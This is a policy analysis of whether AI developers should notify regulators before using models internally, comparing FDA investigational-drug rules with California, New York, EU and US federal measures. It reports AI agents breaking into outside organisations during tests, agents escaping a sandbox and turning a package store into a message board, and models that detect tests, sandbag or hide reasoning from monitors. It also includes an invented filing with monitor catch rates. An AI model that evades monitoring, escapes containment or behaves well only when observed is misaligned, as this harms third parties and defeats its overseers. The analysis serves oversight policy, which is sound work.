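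The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to write two kinds of document. The Safety and Security Framework outlines how the company manages risk in general. The Model Report describes one model's capabilities and test results in detail and explains why the company considers the risk acceptable. The company must update the report when the model changes materially, such as by gaining new tools. A regulator would learn far more from the Model Report, but the Code doesn't require it until the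 company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model in purely internal use, European regulators would mainly see the general framework.

This is in tension with their argument about Recital 97. If building a model into an in-house system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should be due at that point too. It would then be the closest existing counterpart to an IND for internal use, since it would be a detailed filing about a particular model, due when staff begin to rely on it. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer the ordinary meaning of "market" until the Commission or a court says otherwise.

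The Code treats serious incidents separately, and companies report them at any point in a model's life. Kwon and Casper say this includes serious cybersecurity breaches by models that a company never releases. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also on Lawfare, that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Even so, European law looks better suited to that attack than the California definition, with its thresholds of injury and catastrophe.

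The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Within a month the Commission's AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. More than 30 other companies received requests about their training data.

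The Commission could send a developer a request for information about what its staff were using, which could settle the uncertainty about an in-house model faster than a court case would. But the Commission has to know enough to ask, and the developer could contest whether the Act applied.

### Federal policy in the United States

The executive order of 2 June 2026 does not require developers to disclose anything. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Some news reports counted the 30 days back from public release, which can come much later. Either way, the company is not asked to disclose its own staff's earlier use of the model. The White House had still not published its testing framework in September, so outsiders could not easily tell how the arrangement worked in practice.

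A stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has been before Congress since September 2025. As Kwon and Casper describe it, the bill would require anyone developing an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. The evaluators would look for scheming and loss of control, which can arise before any customer uses the system.

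The bill, however, defines deployment as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban does not cover a model that stays inside the company. The developer of such a model might still have to hand over material on request, but officials can't request it from a company they don't know is covered. Kwon and Casper suggest a company could run a highly capable internal system for years without anyone noticing the violation, unless an employee spoke up. A registration duty like New York's would partly solve this problem.

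On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might well examine how a company uses its own models, but such an audit is different from notifying a regulator before a particular model comes into use.

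### Coverage by stage

The table shows how the rules apply to a large developer. "Before" and "after" refer to the start of each stage. The accord has no column because its reported terms are not tied to any stage. The table also omits incident reports because the duty to make them can arise at any time.

| Stage | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | European Union | June 2026 order (voluntary) | Federal bill (not law) |
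|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No notice | To the state, before: a statement about the developer, not the model | To the Commission, often before training ends: notice of a very large model. Disputed if the developer will never sell it | No notice | To the Department of Energy, if it asks |
| Pre-release testing | No notice, even if outsiders do the testing | No further notice | No separate notice | To the government, if the developer chooses: access for testing | To the Department of Energy, if it asks |
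| Internal deployment | To the Office of Emergency Services, usually after: a summary of risk assessments | To the state office or agency, usually after: a summary of risk assessments | Disputed. A Model Report to the AI Office may be due if the use counts as placing on the market | No notice | To the Department of Energy, if it asks |
| Partner access | To the public, before or at the same time, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation | As in California, but Illinois also exempts access for research | To the AI Office, when the model is placed on the market: a Model Report from signatories of the Code | To the government, up to 30 days before, if the developer chooses | To the Department of Energy, if it asks. No deployment without compliance |
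| Public release | To the public, before or at the same time, unless an earlier report covers the same version | As in California | As for partner access, if no report was due earlier | As for partner access, if there were no earlier partners | As for partner access |

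## Which event in AI corresponds to the first human dose

A drug sponsor knows when its 30-day waiting period must end because it knows when someone will take the first dose. A similar rule for AI would need an event that developers can recognise in advance and that comes before the danger. Several events could qualify, because developers run a model many thousands of times in training and tests before anyone relies on it.

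### What makes the drug trigger clear

Giving even one dose of an unapproved drug to one person requires an IND. Under the eCFR rules, the subject may be healthy or ill, and may be a control, someone who doesn't get the new drug and serves as a comparison.

A company cannot avoid an IND by testing a new drug on its own employees, because the definition of a subject has no exception for people who work for the sponsor. The regulations mention employees only as investigators, when a company runs a trial with its own staff. FDA's guidance *Informed Consent* (2023) says that when employers want to enrol their own employees in trials they sponsor, the consent process should keep participation voluntary and minimise pressure from supervisors and colleagues. The guidance isn't binding, but this advice would make little sense if employees were not subjects. Stanford University similarly tells its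 researchers that if employees or laboratory staff swallow or inject a substance solely for a study, that is research and needs their written consent.

Tests in glassware and laboratory animals need no IND and no wait, but other rules apply. Whoever ships the drug must label it "Not for use in humans" and take care that the recipient regularly does such tests and will use the drug only for them. The shipper must record who received each batch, when and how much, keep the records for two years and show them to FDA on request. Unused supplies must go back to the shipper unless it authorises another means of disposal that does not expose people to the drug, for example through animals raised for food. FDA can end the permission to ship if the work is unsafe or is not genuine research. The consent rules elsewhere in the Code of Federal Regulations also exclude laboratory studies from their definition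 of a clinical investigation.

Purpose still matters in borderline cases. According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications (INDs)* (2013), a doctor who prescribes a marketed drug for an unapproved use is treating a patient, while a randomised trial of the same use is a clinical investigation and may need an IND. Whether a substance is a drug also depends on its intended use. A compound that researchers give to healthy volunteers to provoke a bodily response is a drug, but a food people eat for its taste is not.

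Once those questions are settled, the first dose is easy to identify. It is also a sensible deadline for disclosure, because a drug normally endangers the person who takes it and is unlikely to hurt anyone before then. With an AI model, the first person it could harm may have no connection to its first user.

### Three candidate triggers

*First use* is the closest literal equivalent of the first human dose. It occurs when any person, including an employee, gives the model a question or task and receives its output.

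*Real work* begins when someone relies on a model's output for a purpose other than studying the model. An engineer might add code the model wrote to the company's software, or a research team might train another model on data it wrote. When this happens within the developer, it is internal deployment. The trigger would also apply when a partner uses the output for real work.

*Outside reach* begins when the model runs somewhere it could affect the company's code, its training systems, the internet or anything else outside a sealed test environment. This is true even if nobody has given the model useful work to do.

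Developers can evidently recognise some of these events. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment stress tests before it deployed Mythos Preview widely inside the company. A company that can schedule tests before an event can also schedule a filing. But wide deployment comes after first use, and probably after the model's first real work.

### Competing definitions of internal deployment

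The main definitions of internal deployment would place its start at different points. Stix and colleagues require only that a system be available "exclusively" to its developer, so a model could qualify before any employee had used it. Kwon and Casper also require exclusivity, but the system must already be performing tasks, which is close to real work.

Charnock and colleagues would count any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", even if the model is already on sale. These tasks are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the infrastructure on which the company builds and runs its models. Stix and colleagues would count a model that a company keeps to itself and uses only to analyse customers' private data and plan business strategy. Neither task is on Charnock and colleagues' list,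 but Kwon and Casper name both among the high-stakes uses that concern them.

Charnock and colleagues would call a model that only its developer can use an "unreleased model", and their answer to this example is that such a model, once in use, is very likely to do privileged tasks anyway. That assumption is fair for a laboratory whose main business is building models, but less safe for a company that earns its money from advertising or social media.

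The word "exclusively" is less of a problem for a duty that begins before use than for a continuing duty, because a developer would normally file while the model was still in-house, and a later sale would not undo the filing. The word still leaves a loophole, because a developer could give one friendly customer access on the first day and argue that the model had never been exclusively internal.

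The definitions also cover different things. Charnock and colleagues refer to models, while Stix and colleagues refer to systems, which include the prompts and databases around a model because these strongly affect what it can do. A company that connects an old model to a new database has arguably built a new system but not a new model.

None of these definitions depends on what the model can access. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that internal use has a natural point for a report, since developers keep retraining and reconnecting their systems. They would require a report whenever the developer's use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They accept that significant changes may be frequent and that developers might then rush their reports. Their objection is a reason not to rely on one event for the whole life of a model, but it is a weaker argument against requiring a first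 notice, because a system that changes daily still has a first day of use.

### Seven hard cases

Each row of the table except the last is something a developer does for the first time with a new model. The final column gives a judgement about whether the developer should tell an outside authority beforehand, based on whether the model could seriously harm people outside the company before they could know about it.

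| Case | First use | Real work | Outside reach | Should notice come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark on a sealed machine | Unclear | No | No | No |
| A training run with internet tools | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outside firm's cyber evaluation | Yes | No | Only if the environment leaks | Yes, unless someone has checked the seal |
| Twenty safety staff questioning a model | Yes | No | No, if they work in a sealed environment | No |
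| A company-wide coding agent that can change training code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dozen partner firms with early access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small update to a model already in use | Only if it counts as a new model | Only if it counts as a new model | Only if it adds reach or counts as a new model | Depends on the change |

#### First use

First use is the worst candidate, although it looks most like a first dose. It covers the twenty safety staff, who are about as numerous as the subjects of a phase 1 trial. But they are finding out what the model can do, which a regulator would want to read in the filing. Making them wait for a filing would be like requiring an IND before the animal studies. They might take away something harmful, such as working attack code, but a rule on what they may copy would deal with that better than a filing.

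The first-use trigger is also hard to apply to benchmarks and training. A person starts the benchmark or training program, but the program sets the tasks and may score the answers without anyone reading them. If an engineer reads a few answers from a half-trained model to check its progress, that literally counts as first use. The developer would then have to file before the finished model existed, and could say little about its abilities.

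#### Real work

Treating a model's first use for real work as the equivalent of the first human dose gives the right result for the coding agent, the partner firms, the benchmark and the safety staff. But it does not cover the training run or the cyber evaluation, and most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in training or testing.

Its other weakness is that purpose can be ambiguous, as it is for the doctor with the marketed drug. Engineers could try a coding agent on live tasks for six weeks and call this an evaluation. The state laws' exception for access mainly intended for evaluation has the same problem. A legislature could reduce it by making the rule depend on how the company uses the output. If the company keeps the agent's code or trains another model on its data, the agent has done real work, even if the company calls the project an evaluation.

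#### Outside reach

A trigger based on outside reach covers the training run with internet tools, where the other triggers fail or are unclear. The cyber evaluation is harder to cover, because in the tests that led Claude to break into real companies, both Anthropic and its contractor believed that the model had no internet access. If the duty depended on the actual connection, a developer could break the law without knowing it. Basing the duty on the developer's belief would remove it where it matters most, when a developer wrongly believes that the model is offline.

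The shipping rules for laboratory drugs suggest exempting a sealed test from filing only if someone has checked the seal beforehand and recorded the check. Testing the connection would probably have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's case. It might not have helped OpenAI, whose models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

This trigger could also cover too much. A model that can only look things up on the web still sends requests to other people's computers. Limiting the duty to models that can change outside systems would exclude many harmless cases, but that distinction is hard to maintain. For example, OpenAI's agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, though the company had provided it for a different purpose. Since developers now train many models to use tools, filings under this trigger would often be due before training had ended.

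A sealed model can still affect the outside world if staff take the experimental designs or training data it produces out of the environment and use them. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which models passed behavioural traits to other models through hidden signals in training data. A trigger based on real work would cover such use, so it complements one based on outside reach. A rule requiring notice before a model is used for real work or gains outside reach, whichever comes first, would cover the coding agent, the partner firms and the training run, but not sealed tests. It would also cover the cyber evaluation unless someone had checked that the environment was sealed.

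It would not help against theft during training. That would take an earlier notice, such as the EU's for very large models.

#### Small updates

A filing requirement triggered by a first event is hard to apply to a model that is updated. If updates don't count as new models, the developer can keep updating it without filing again. If every update counts, a developer that retrains a model daily has to file daily.

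FDA faces this problem when deciding whether a trial of a marketed drug needs an IND. Its 2013 guidance calls the question of whether a changed use significantly raises the risk "the most difficult issue" in that decision. Changing a tablet's colour or a capsule's size so that subjects can't tell which treatment they are getting is generally low risk. Changes to injections or protein products may be riskier, since new packaging alone can affect how the body responds to a protein.

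AI developers have much less experience judging which changes are minor. A short round of extra training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, while a longer one may change little that matters. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework covers internal agents that substantially advance the capability frontier. That test would miss an update that weakened safeguards without making the model more capable. Considering which outside systems the model can change solves part of the problem, because an update that lets it change a new one is a new event even if the weights stay the same. When an update should require another filing is a separate question, tied to how long developers would have to wait.

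### Consent and risk to other people

Trial subjects agree to take part and mostly bear any harm themselves. FDA's consent rules require investigators to explain the study in language subjects understand and to give them enough opportunity to decide. If new safety information appears during the trial, subjects may need to hear it and have another chance to ask questions. FDA tells researchers that healthy volunteers in phase 1 typically get no direct benefit. Under the 2023 guidance, ethics boards may not count payment as a benefit that justifies the risk.

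The organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 had not consented, and some didn't know about the break-ins. The developers' own staff, who were not the main people at risk, knew they were working with an experimental model. However, an engineer whose team has adopted a new coding agent may have less freedom to refuse it than FDA would expect an employee in a drug trial to have.

Drug law counts employees who take part in drug trials as subjects because the drug might injure them. When a developer's staff use an AI model, the greater danger is that the model will harm somebody else. The precedent therefore does not show that AI staff need similar protection, but it does counter the claim that internal use is a private matter because only employees are involved.

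#### The case against borrowing the rule

The IND rules were designed mainly to protect trial subjects, whose safety and rights are a stated objective of FDA's review in every phase. FDA may waive a requirement if, among other conditions, the waiver poses no significant and unreasonable risk to them. The rules barely cover other people, though the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* does require an environmental assessment or a claim that the trial is exempt from one.

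Because a first trial doses only volunteers who have consented, FDA reviewers can ask a fairly narrow question, such as whether a given dose is reasonable for 24 people. Someone reviewing an AI model would have to consider harm to anyone whose systems the model might reach, with no consent form to check and no defined group to protect. The law usually deals with harm to strangers afterwards, by letting them sue or by prosecuting the person responsible. On this view, the IND is a poor model for internal AI deployment, which has no counterpart to the relationship between a trial's sponsor and its volunteers.

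#### The case for telling someone outside

Consent also lets people protect themselves. A volunteer who dislikes the risk can refuse to join a trial or leave it later. Hugging Face could not refuse or withdraw, and being able to sue afterwards does little to help an organisation that has not noticed the break-in. If a company must notify the government before exposing a few informed volunteers to a risk, it is hard to see why it should not have to do so before exposing strangers to one.

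Drug law is stricter for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, where official permission and publicity take the place of the patient's agreement. Before the research begins, the sponsor must get FDA's written authorisation, consult the communities involved, and publicly disclose the plans and risks. By contrast, FDA will not normally reveal that an ordinary IND exists unless somebody has already made it public.

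The comparison has limits. Patients in an emergency trial belong to a group that researchers can describe in advance, and the trial must offer them some prospect of direct benefit. A company that an AI agent happens to attack gets no benefit. Its risk from any one test is also very small, whereas every patient in a trial's treatment group receives the drug.

The argument for outside notice still seems the stronger of the two, because an authority can act for people whom nobody can identify or ask beforehand. It could warn likely targets or tell other developers about a leaking test environment. But this reason differs from the one behind the IND. It supports a filing about what the model can reach and how the developer contains it, and the consent forms and ethics boards used in research ethics would add little.

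### Laboratory-developed tests

FDA also has a long history of letting organisations use their own products without filing first. A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and runs, for example to find mutations in a tumour. If a manufacturer sold the same test as a kit to other laboratories, FDA would regulate it as a medical device and, depending on the risk, review it before sale. Congress gave FDA broad powers over devices in 1976. The agency maintained that these powers covered in-house tests too, but generally chose not to apply them to those tests.

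In-house tests can do serious harm. A false result may lead a patient to have the wrong treatment or none, and the patient is unlikely to know who made the test. FDA came to think these tests had become too complex and too widely used to leave alone, so in May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out their special treatment over four years. A laboratory trade association and a professional society sued. On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck down the rule. He held that a laboratory's test is a professional service, while a "device" under the statute is a physical product. Congress had also passed a separate law in 1988 under which another federal agency oversees the quality of laboratories. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulation.

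Opponents of a filing duty for internal AI can fairly cite this history. Drug law covers even a single dose given to one employee, but FDA law has no general principle that an organisation must file before it uses its own product. Whether it must file depends on the legal category in which Congress and FDA have put the product, not simply on whether the product enters the body. For example, the IND rules count a biological product used for diagnosis in a test tube as an investigational new drug, though they exempt a few blood-typing products and similar reagents when these only confirm the result of an established test.

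The ruling is weaker support for leaving internal AI unregulated. Jordan interpreted the existing statute, which Congress can still change. Unlike AI developers, laboratories must meet federal quality standards and accept inspections. They also send their results to outside doctors and patients, so their tests are more like a model that a company hosts and sells access to than a coding agent whose output stays inside the company.

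The case is most useful as a warning about drafting. FDA claimed for decades that a statute about devices covered tests that never left the laboratory, and lost in court when it tried to act on that claim. A regulator that applied a law about "deploying" a model or placing it on the market to internal AI use could lose the same way. If legislators want notice before a developer's own staff rely on a model, or before a model under test can reach outside systems, they should name those events in the statute.

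## The contents, secrecy and reliability of a filing before internal use

A law that required a filing before internal use would also have to specify the filing's contents. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that California's and New York's rules on quarterly summaries leave much of the content up to developers. Three groups published fuller lists of what to include in 2026, and most of the items have a rough counterpart in an IND.

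### Proposed contents

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four categories. *Capabilities* include how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research and programming, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to such models. *Usage* means the tasks staff give it, how long it works without human steering, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. *Safety mitigations* are the safeguards and the company's own attempts to defeat them. *Governance* includes who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and how it would respond to worrying behaviour.

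Developers may not be able to answer everything at once, so Charnock and colleagues prioritize four questions: what behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process humans review.

Maheshwari and colleagues' guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is built around three risk factors taken from METR. A developer reports whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm, and then does the same for employees who might misuse it. Test scores are evidence about means. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, in which the model seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how closely people and software monitor it. The developer uses all this to build a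 safety case, a structured argument that the use is acceptably safe. The safety case has to include the strongest counterarguments and explain any evidence it leaves out.

"Acceptably safe" here means that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI already poses. Developers therefore don't have to prove that there is no risk at all, but the standard loosens as public models become more dangerous. FDA reviewers, by contrast, ask whether the risk to a trial's subjects is reasonable, and a sponsor could not satisfy them merely by showing that a drug already on sale is just as toxic.

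On 10 August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, released a plan for federal law called *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Its disclosure rules cover the automation of AI research. Developers would file every quarter and within four business days of discovering a significant change, a pattern taken from listed companies' reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main figures are ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing used for autonomous work and the share of autonomous output that a person examines. Developers would also report whether supervisors can step in before that output enters wider use, and whether they have the time and information to assess it. In October, the group also proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported for Defense One.

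| | IND | Charnock and colleagues | Maheshwari and colleagues | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product | Composition and manufacturing | Relation to public models | Comparison with public models | No separate item |
| Earlier tests | Animal studies | Scores for capability and misalignment | Capability scores, honeypot tests | Tests of the ability to automate AI research |
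| Planned use | Trial protocol | Tasks and autonomy | Tasks and permissions | Share of computing for autonomous work |
| Protection | Safety monitoring and stopping rules | Safeguards, attempts to defeat them, planned responses | Monitoring and tests of controls | Share of output that people examine |
| People | Investigators and safety monitors | Who has access, rules for staff | Vetting of staff, access by tier | A named officer responsible for the safety framework |
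| Experience so far | Earlier human use, withdrawals abroad | Recent incidents | Misbehaviour seen in internal use | Incidents, under a separate duty |

The proposals differ from an IND most in how much raw evidence they require. An IND gives FDA full tabulations of the main animal studies. Charnock and colleagues mostly list questions that a developer could answer in a paragraph each. Maheshwari and colleagues want more detail, in a technical annex with the prompts, the software around the model and the scoring rules for every test. The history of European drug regulation supports requiring the annex. Carpenter and Ezell recall that European regulators once accepted files that summarised experiments without reporting them fully, and later moved towards the stricter American practice.

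None of the three groups set a deadline that falls clearly before first use. Maheshwari and colleagues want a report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use, but they allow 14 days for a full update once the old safety case is out of date. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, so with 14 days allowed, the company could have reported on it as late as 10 March. A filing before use would need the same contents, but the company would have to finish the safety case before its staff started using the model.

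Nobody has measured how much work such a filing would take. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. They expect later reports to take little work because developers can reuse existing test results. This is plausible for companies that publish long system cards. But drug sponsors run unnecessary tests because FDA's guidance is vague, which suggests that the amount of work would depend a good deal on how clearly the regulator described what it wanted.

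### A filing for a coding agent

The company, the agent and all the figures below are invented. Engineers are about to let the agent edit the code that trains the company's next model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Internal version 7.2, a further-trained variant of the company's public model |
| Event | First write access to training code, planned for 1 March 2027 |
| Difference from the public model | Solves 71% of a sample of the company's own programming tasks (public model: 52%). Lacks the public model's filter for hacking requests |
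| Work | Repairs faults, writes experiments and proposes about 1,200 changes to training code a day |
| Reach | Can edit code and start small training runs. Cannot reach stored model weights, customer data or the internet |
| Check on reach | An outside firm spent five days in February trying to reach the internet from the agent's environment, and failed |
| Human control | One of 30 engineers must approve each change before it takes effect |
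| Monitoring | A second model reads every session and alerts staff, who can cut off access at any hour |
| Tests of behaviour | 2,000 sessions in which the agent seemed to be unobserved, with no serious unauthorised action. In 240 of them its written reasoning mentioned that this might be a test |
| Tests of safeguards | Staff instructed the agent to hide 200 harmful changes. The monitor caught 184, and engineers caught 9 of the other 16 |
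| Staff will stop the agent if | It tries to disable monitoring, copy itself or obtain model weights |
| Strongest counterargument | The agent may recognise more tests than its written reasoning reveals |
| Responsible person | The head of research, by name. 400 employees will have access |
| New filing if | The agent gains access to another system, loses a safeguard or becomes substantially more capable |
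| Attached | Full test results, prompts and scoring rules. Separate annex on the vetting of staff |

An official who knew little about the company's technology could still find things to ask about. If 30 engineers share 1,200 changes a day, each has 40 to review, which leaves 12 minutes per change in an eight-hour day with no other work. The official could ask whether that is enough time to understand a change to training code, and Americans for Responsible Innovation would have developers report on this. The official would also notice that 7 of the 200 harmful changes, or 3.5%, got past both the monitor and the engineers. The company might respond by limiting the number of changes or by having two engineers approve the riskiest ones.

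### Who would see the filing

Section 312.130 of FDA's regulations bars the agency from revealing that an IND exists unless someone has already made this public. The agency generally keeps the data in the file confidential too, with small exceptions. For example, someone who has taken the drug can ask for a copy of a safety report about their own case.

A separate law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, requires sponsors to register most later-phase drug trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Phase 1 trials are exempt, though some appear in the database because the National Institutes of Health requires registration of the trials it funds and leading medical journals refuse to publish unregistered ones. But a company that pays for its own phase 1 trial can generally give a new drug to its first volunteers without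 telling the American public.

The drug precedent therefore supports confidential notice more directly than publication. An important limit is that drug trial volunteers learn about the risks from the consent form, whereas secrecy about an AI agent would leave the people it might harm uninformed.

Developers would have commercial reasons to want their filings kept confidential. The share of computing a company devotes to internal models reveals something about its research strategy, and a list of tasks could show competitors new uses for AI. Charnock and colleagues also worry that rivals who read about a large shift towards internal use might speed up their own automated research.

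Security is a better reason for secrecy than commercial interest. A detailed account of the monitoring would help anyone who wanted to evade it, including a misbehaving model that obtained a copy. Maheshwari and colleagues would put information about vetting and access controls in a separate confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could exploit those details. A government office that held such files from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies, so it would also need good security.

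Publication can also make companies less candid. Charnock and colleagues fear that developers might examine their own practices less closely if they had to publish whatever they found. A developer could also use a competitor's published weaknesses as an excuse not to improve its own safeguards.

A wholly secret filing protects people only if the officials who read it act on it, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have. Other developers cannot learn from it either, whereas a public statement by OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records for break-ins. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats the production of information as one of the main benefits of FDA review. Companies have to document how their drugs work, and FDA turns much of this material into a form the public can use. But for a new drug, FDA publishes most of it only at approval or later. A model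 that stays inside the company never reaches a comparable point, so if a rule delayed publication until release, the information might never be published.

Americans for Responsible Innovation propose that the government keep the filings confidential and exempt trade secrets in them from the Freedom of Information Act. Developers would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, where the information is less commercially sensitive, and the government would publish combined figures for the industry. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay before the public learns how internal and public models are related.

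A legislature could combine these ideas by requiring a short public summary on a fixed date, perhaps six months after the filing, whether or not the company had released the model. The summary could state that an unreleased model is editing training code, what kinds of safeguards apply and whether any serious incidents have occurred. It would not have to explain how the monitor works. This would be more than FDA reveals about an IND, because the people put at risk by internal deployment, unlike trial subjects, would not have consented to it.

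### How far a regulator could rely on it

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that allow FDA to regulate drugs by approval, and they think frontier AI may not meet them yet. Approval requires stronger evidence than notice does, because the regulator has to decide whether the product may go ahead. An official can learn from a notice who is running which model, and with what permissions, even if nobody could calculate the risk from it. But the official has to be able to trust the notice.

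#### An identifiable product

A drug regulator can combine evidence from thousands of patients because they all take the same molecule. But an AI model keeps changing, so a test result for last month's version may not hold for today's.

The best reply is to register a particular version of a model in a particular role. The AI Now Institute concluded that FDA-style review suits applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong with a model that has no fixed use. A coding agent with a defined job and known permissions is much closer to an application. If a company uses several similar models, Maheshwari and colleagues would let it report on the riskiest one and explain why the argument also covers the others.

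They are too lenient about small changes, though. They would not require a new report when a developer adds a single tool, although the developer could mention it in the next quarterly report. But one tool may be all an agent needs to reach the internet or the training code. A list of the systems an agent can change would better show whether the product still matches the filing.

#### Known firms

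Drug sponsors are easy to find because developing a drug is expensive and a company must openly claim its molecule to get a patent. Regulated firms also set up departments to deal with FDA, which makes them easier to observe. The leading AI developers are just as well known today, and the rising cost of training may keep their number small. But Carpenter and Ezell note that more efficient methods could let smaller organisations build capable models or substantially alter existing ones. Such organisations would have fewer people to write reports.

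New York and Illinois will require registration from 2027, but registration identifies only the companies that come forward. Computing records could help find the others, because frontier models are trained in large data centres, whose operators can see how much computing each customer uses. A plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover any developer that has started a training run of at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because neither test depends on revenue, the plan would cover well-funded laboratories without customers, which California's revenue threshold largely excludes.

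Computing records can show that someone has trained a large model, but they are much less useful for showing when staff began to rely on it. Some developers own their data centres, so no independent operator has the records. Carpenter and Ezell warn that companies could move to countries with weaker rules, which matters more for AI than for drugs because the harm can spread across borders.

#### Tests that measure the risk

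Drug reviewers know many of the injuries to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades and have standard ways to measure it and estimate its likelihood. No such statistics exist for an AI agent that sabotages research. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish harms that people can name but cannot assign a probability to from harms that nobody has imagined. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly try what they have already thought of. Regulators had the same problem with stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

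Unlike drug sponsors, AI developers can repeat a test thousands of times, but even a large test can miss rare behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, about one run in 23,500 led to a real break-in. If the invented coding agent did something equally serious at the same rate, a test of 2,000 sessions would find nothing about 92% of the time. The company would need roughly 70,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. In real use, at 1,200 sessions a day, the agent would pass 23,500 sessions in 20 days. The rate is only an illustration, since office work may well be safer than a hacking test, but the clean result in the example filing is still weaker evidence than it looks.

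More sessions don't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models often can. Such a model could behave well only when observed, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for sandbagging in its 24-hour review before wide internal use. A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as Claude Mythos 5 did with the internet. In either case, the model may behave differently in tests than in actual use.

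Developers try to detect this by reading the model's written reasoning, as the company does in the example. That evidence is less reliable if the training process judged the model on its written reasoning, because the model may have learned to leave suspicious thoughts out of the text while still acting on them. Maheshwari and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models this way, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much this training had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

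Drug tests can mislead too, as the monkey studies of TGN1412 did, but FDA kept asking for safety data afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining several kinds of test, including studies of a model's internal workings, so that one method may catch what another misses. A filing would probably do better to rely less on test scores and more on what the agent can access. An inspector can check settings and logs to see whether the agent has access to the model weights, but cannot inspect its motives this way.

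That answer will get worse with time. Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important ones, because very capable models with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity to do harm. They consider controls alone a fragile defence against a powerful misaligned model. An official could therefore rely most on filings about agents with narrow permissions and least on filings about the most worrying agents.

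#### Visible testing and development

Testing a drug on people in secret is difficult because hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians take part. Doctors and insurers would notice an unapproved drug on the market. Even so, companies do not always complete the studies they have committed to. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had promised 85 further studies and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later.

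An AI developer can test and use a model on its own computers without involving anyone else. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the public first heard of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, not from OpenAI. If the agents had attacked a less watchful company, their activities might have stayed hidden for longer.

Outside evaluators with access to the company's systems are the best remedy so far. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In 2026 METR also carried out the first assessment of internal risk to cover several developers at once, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use the strongest models they had in-house. These examples show that outsiders can check a developer's claims without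 publishing its secrets. But the companies took part voluntarily, so one with something to hide could have refused.

Several American proposals would make outside checks compulsory:

- The Frontier Act, a House bill from July, would let a Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess developers' practices, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
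- Anthropic has drafted a bill under which evaluators registered with the department would regularly review developers and their models, and would report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation would have government staff do all the examinations at first, because they see no healthy market of private evaluators yet.

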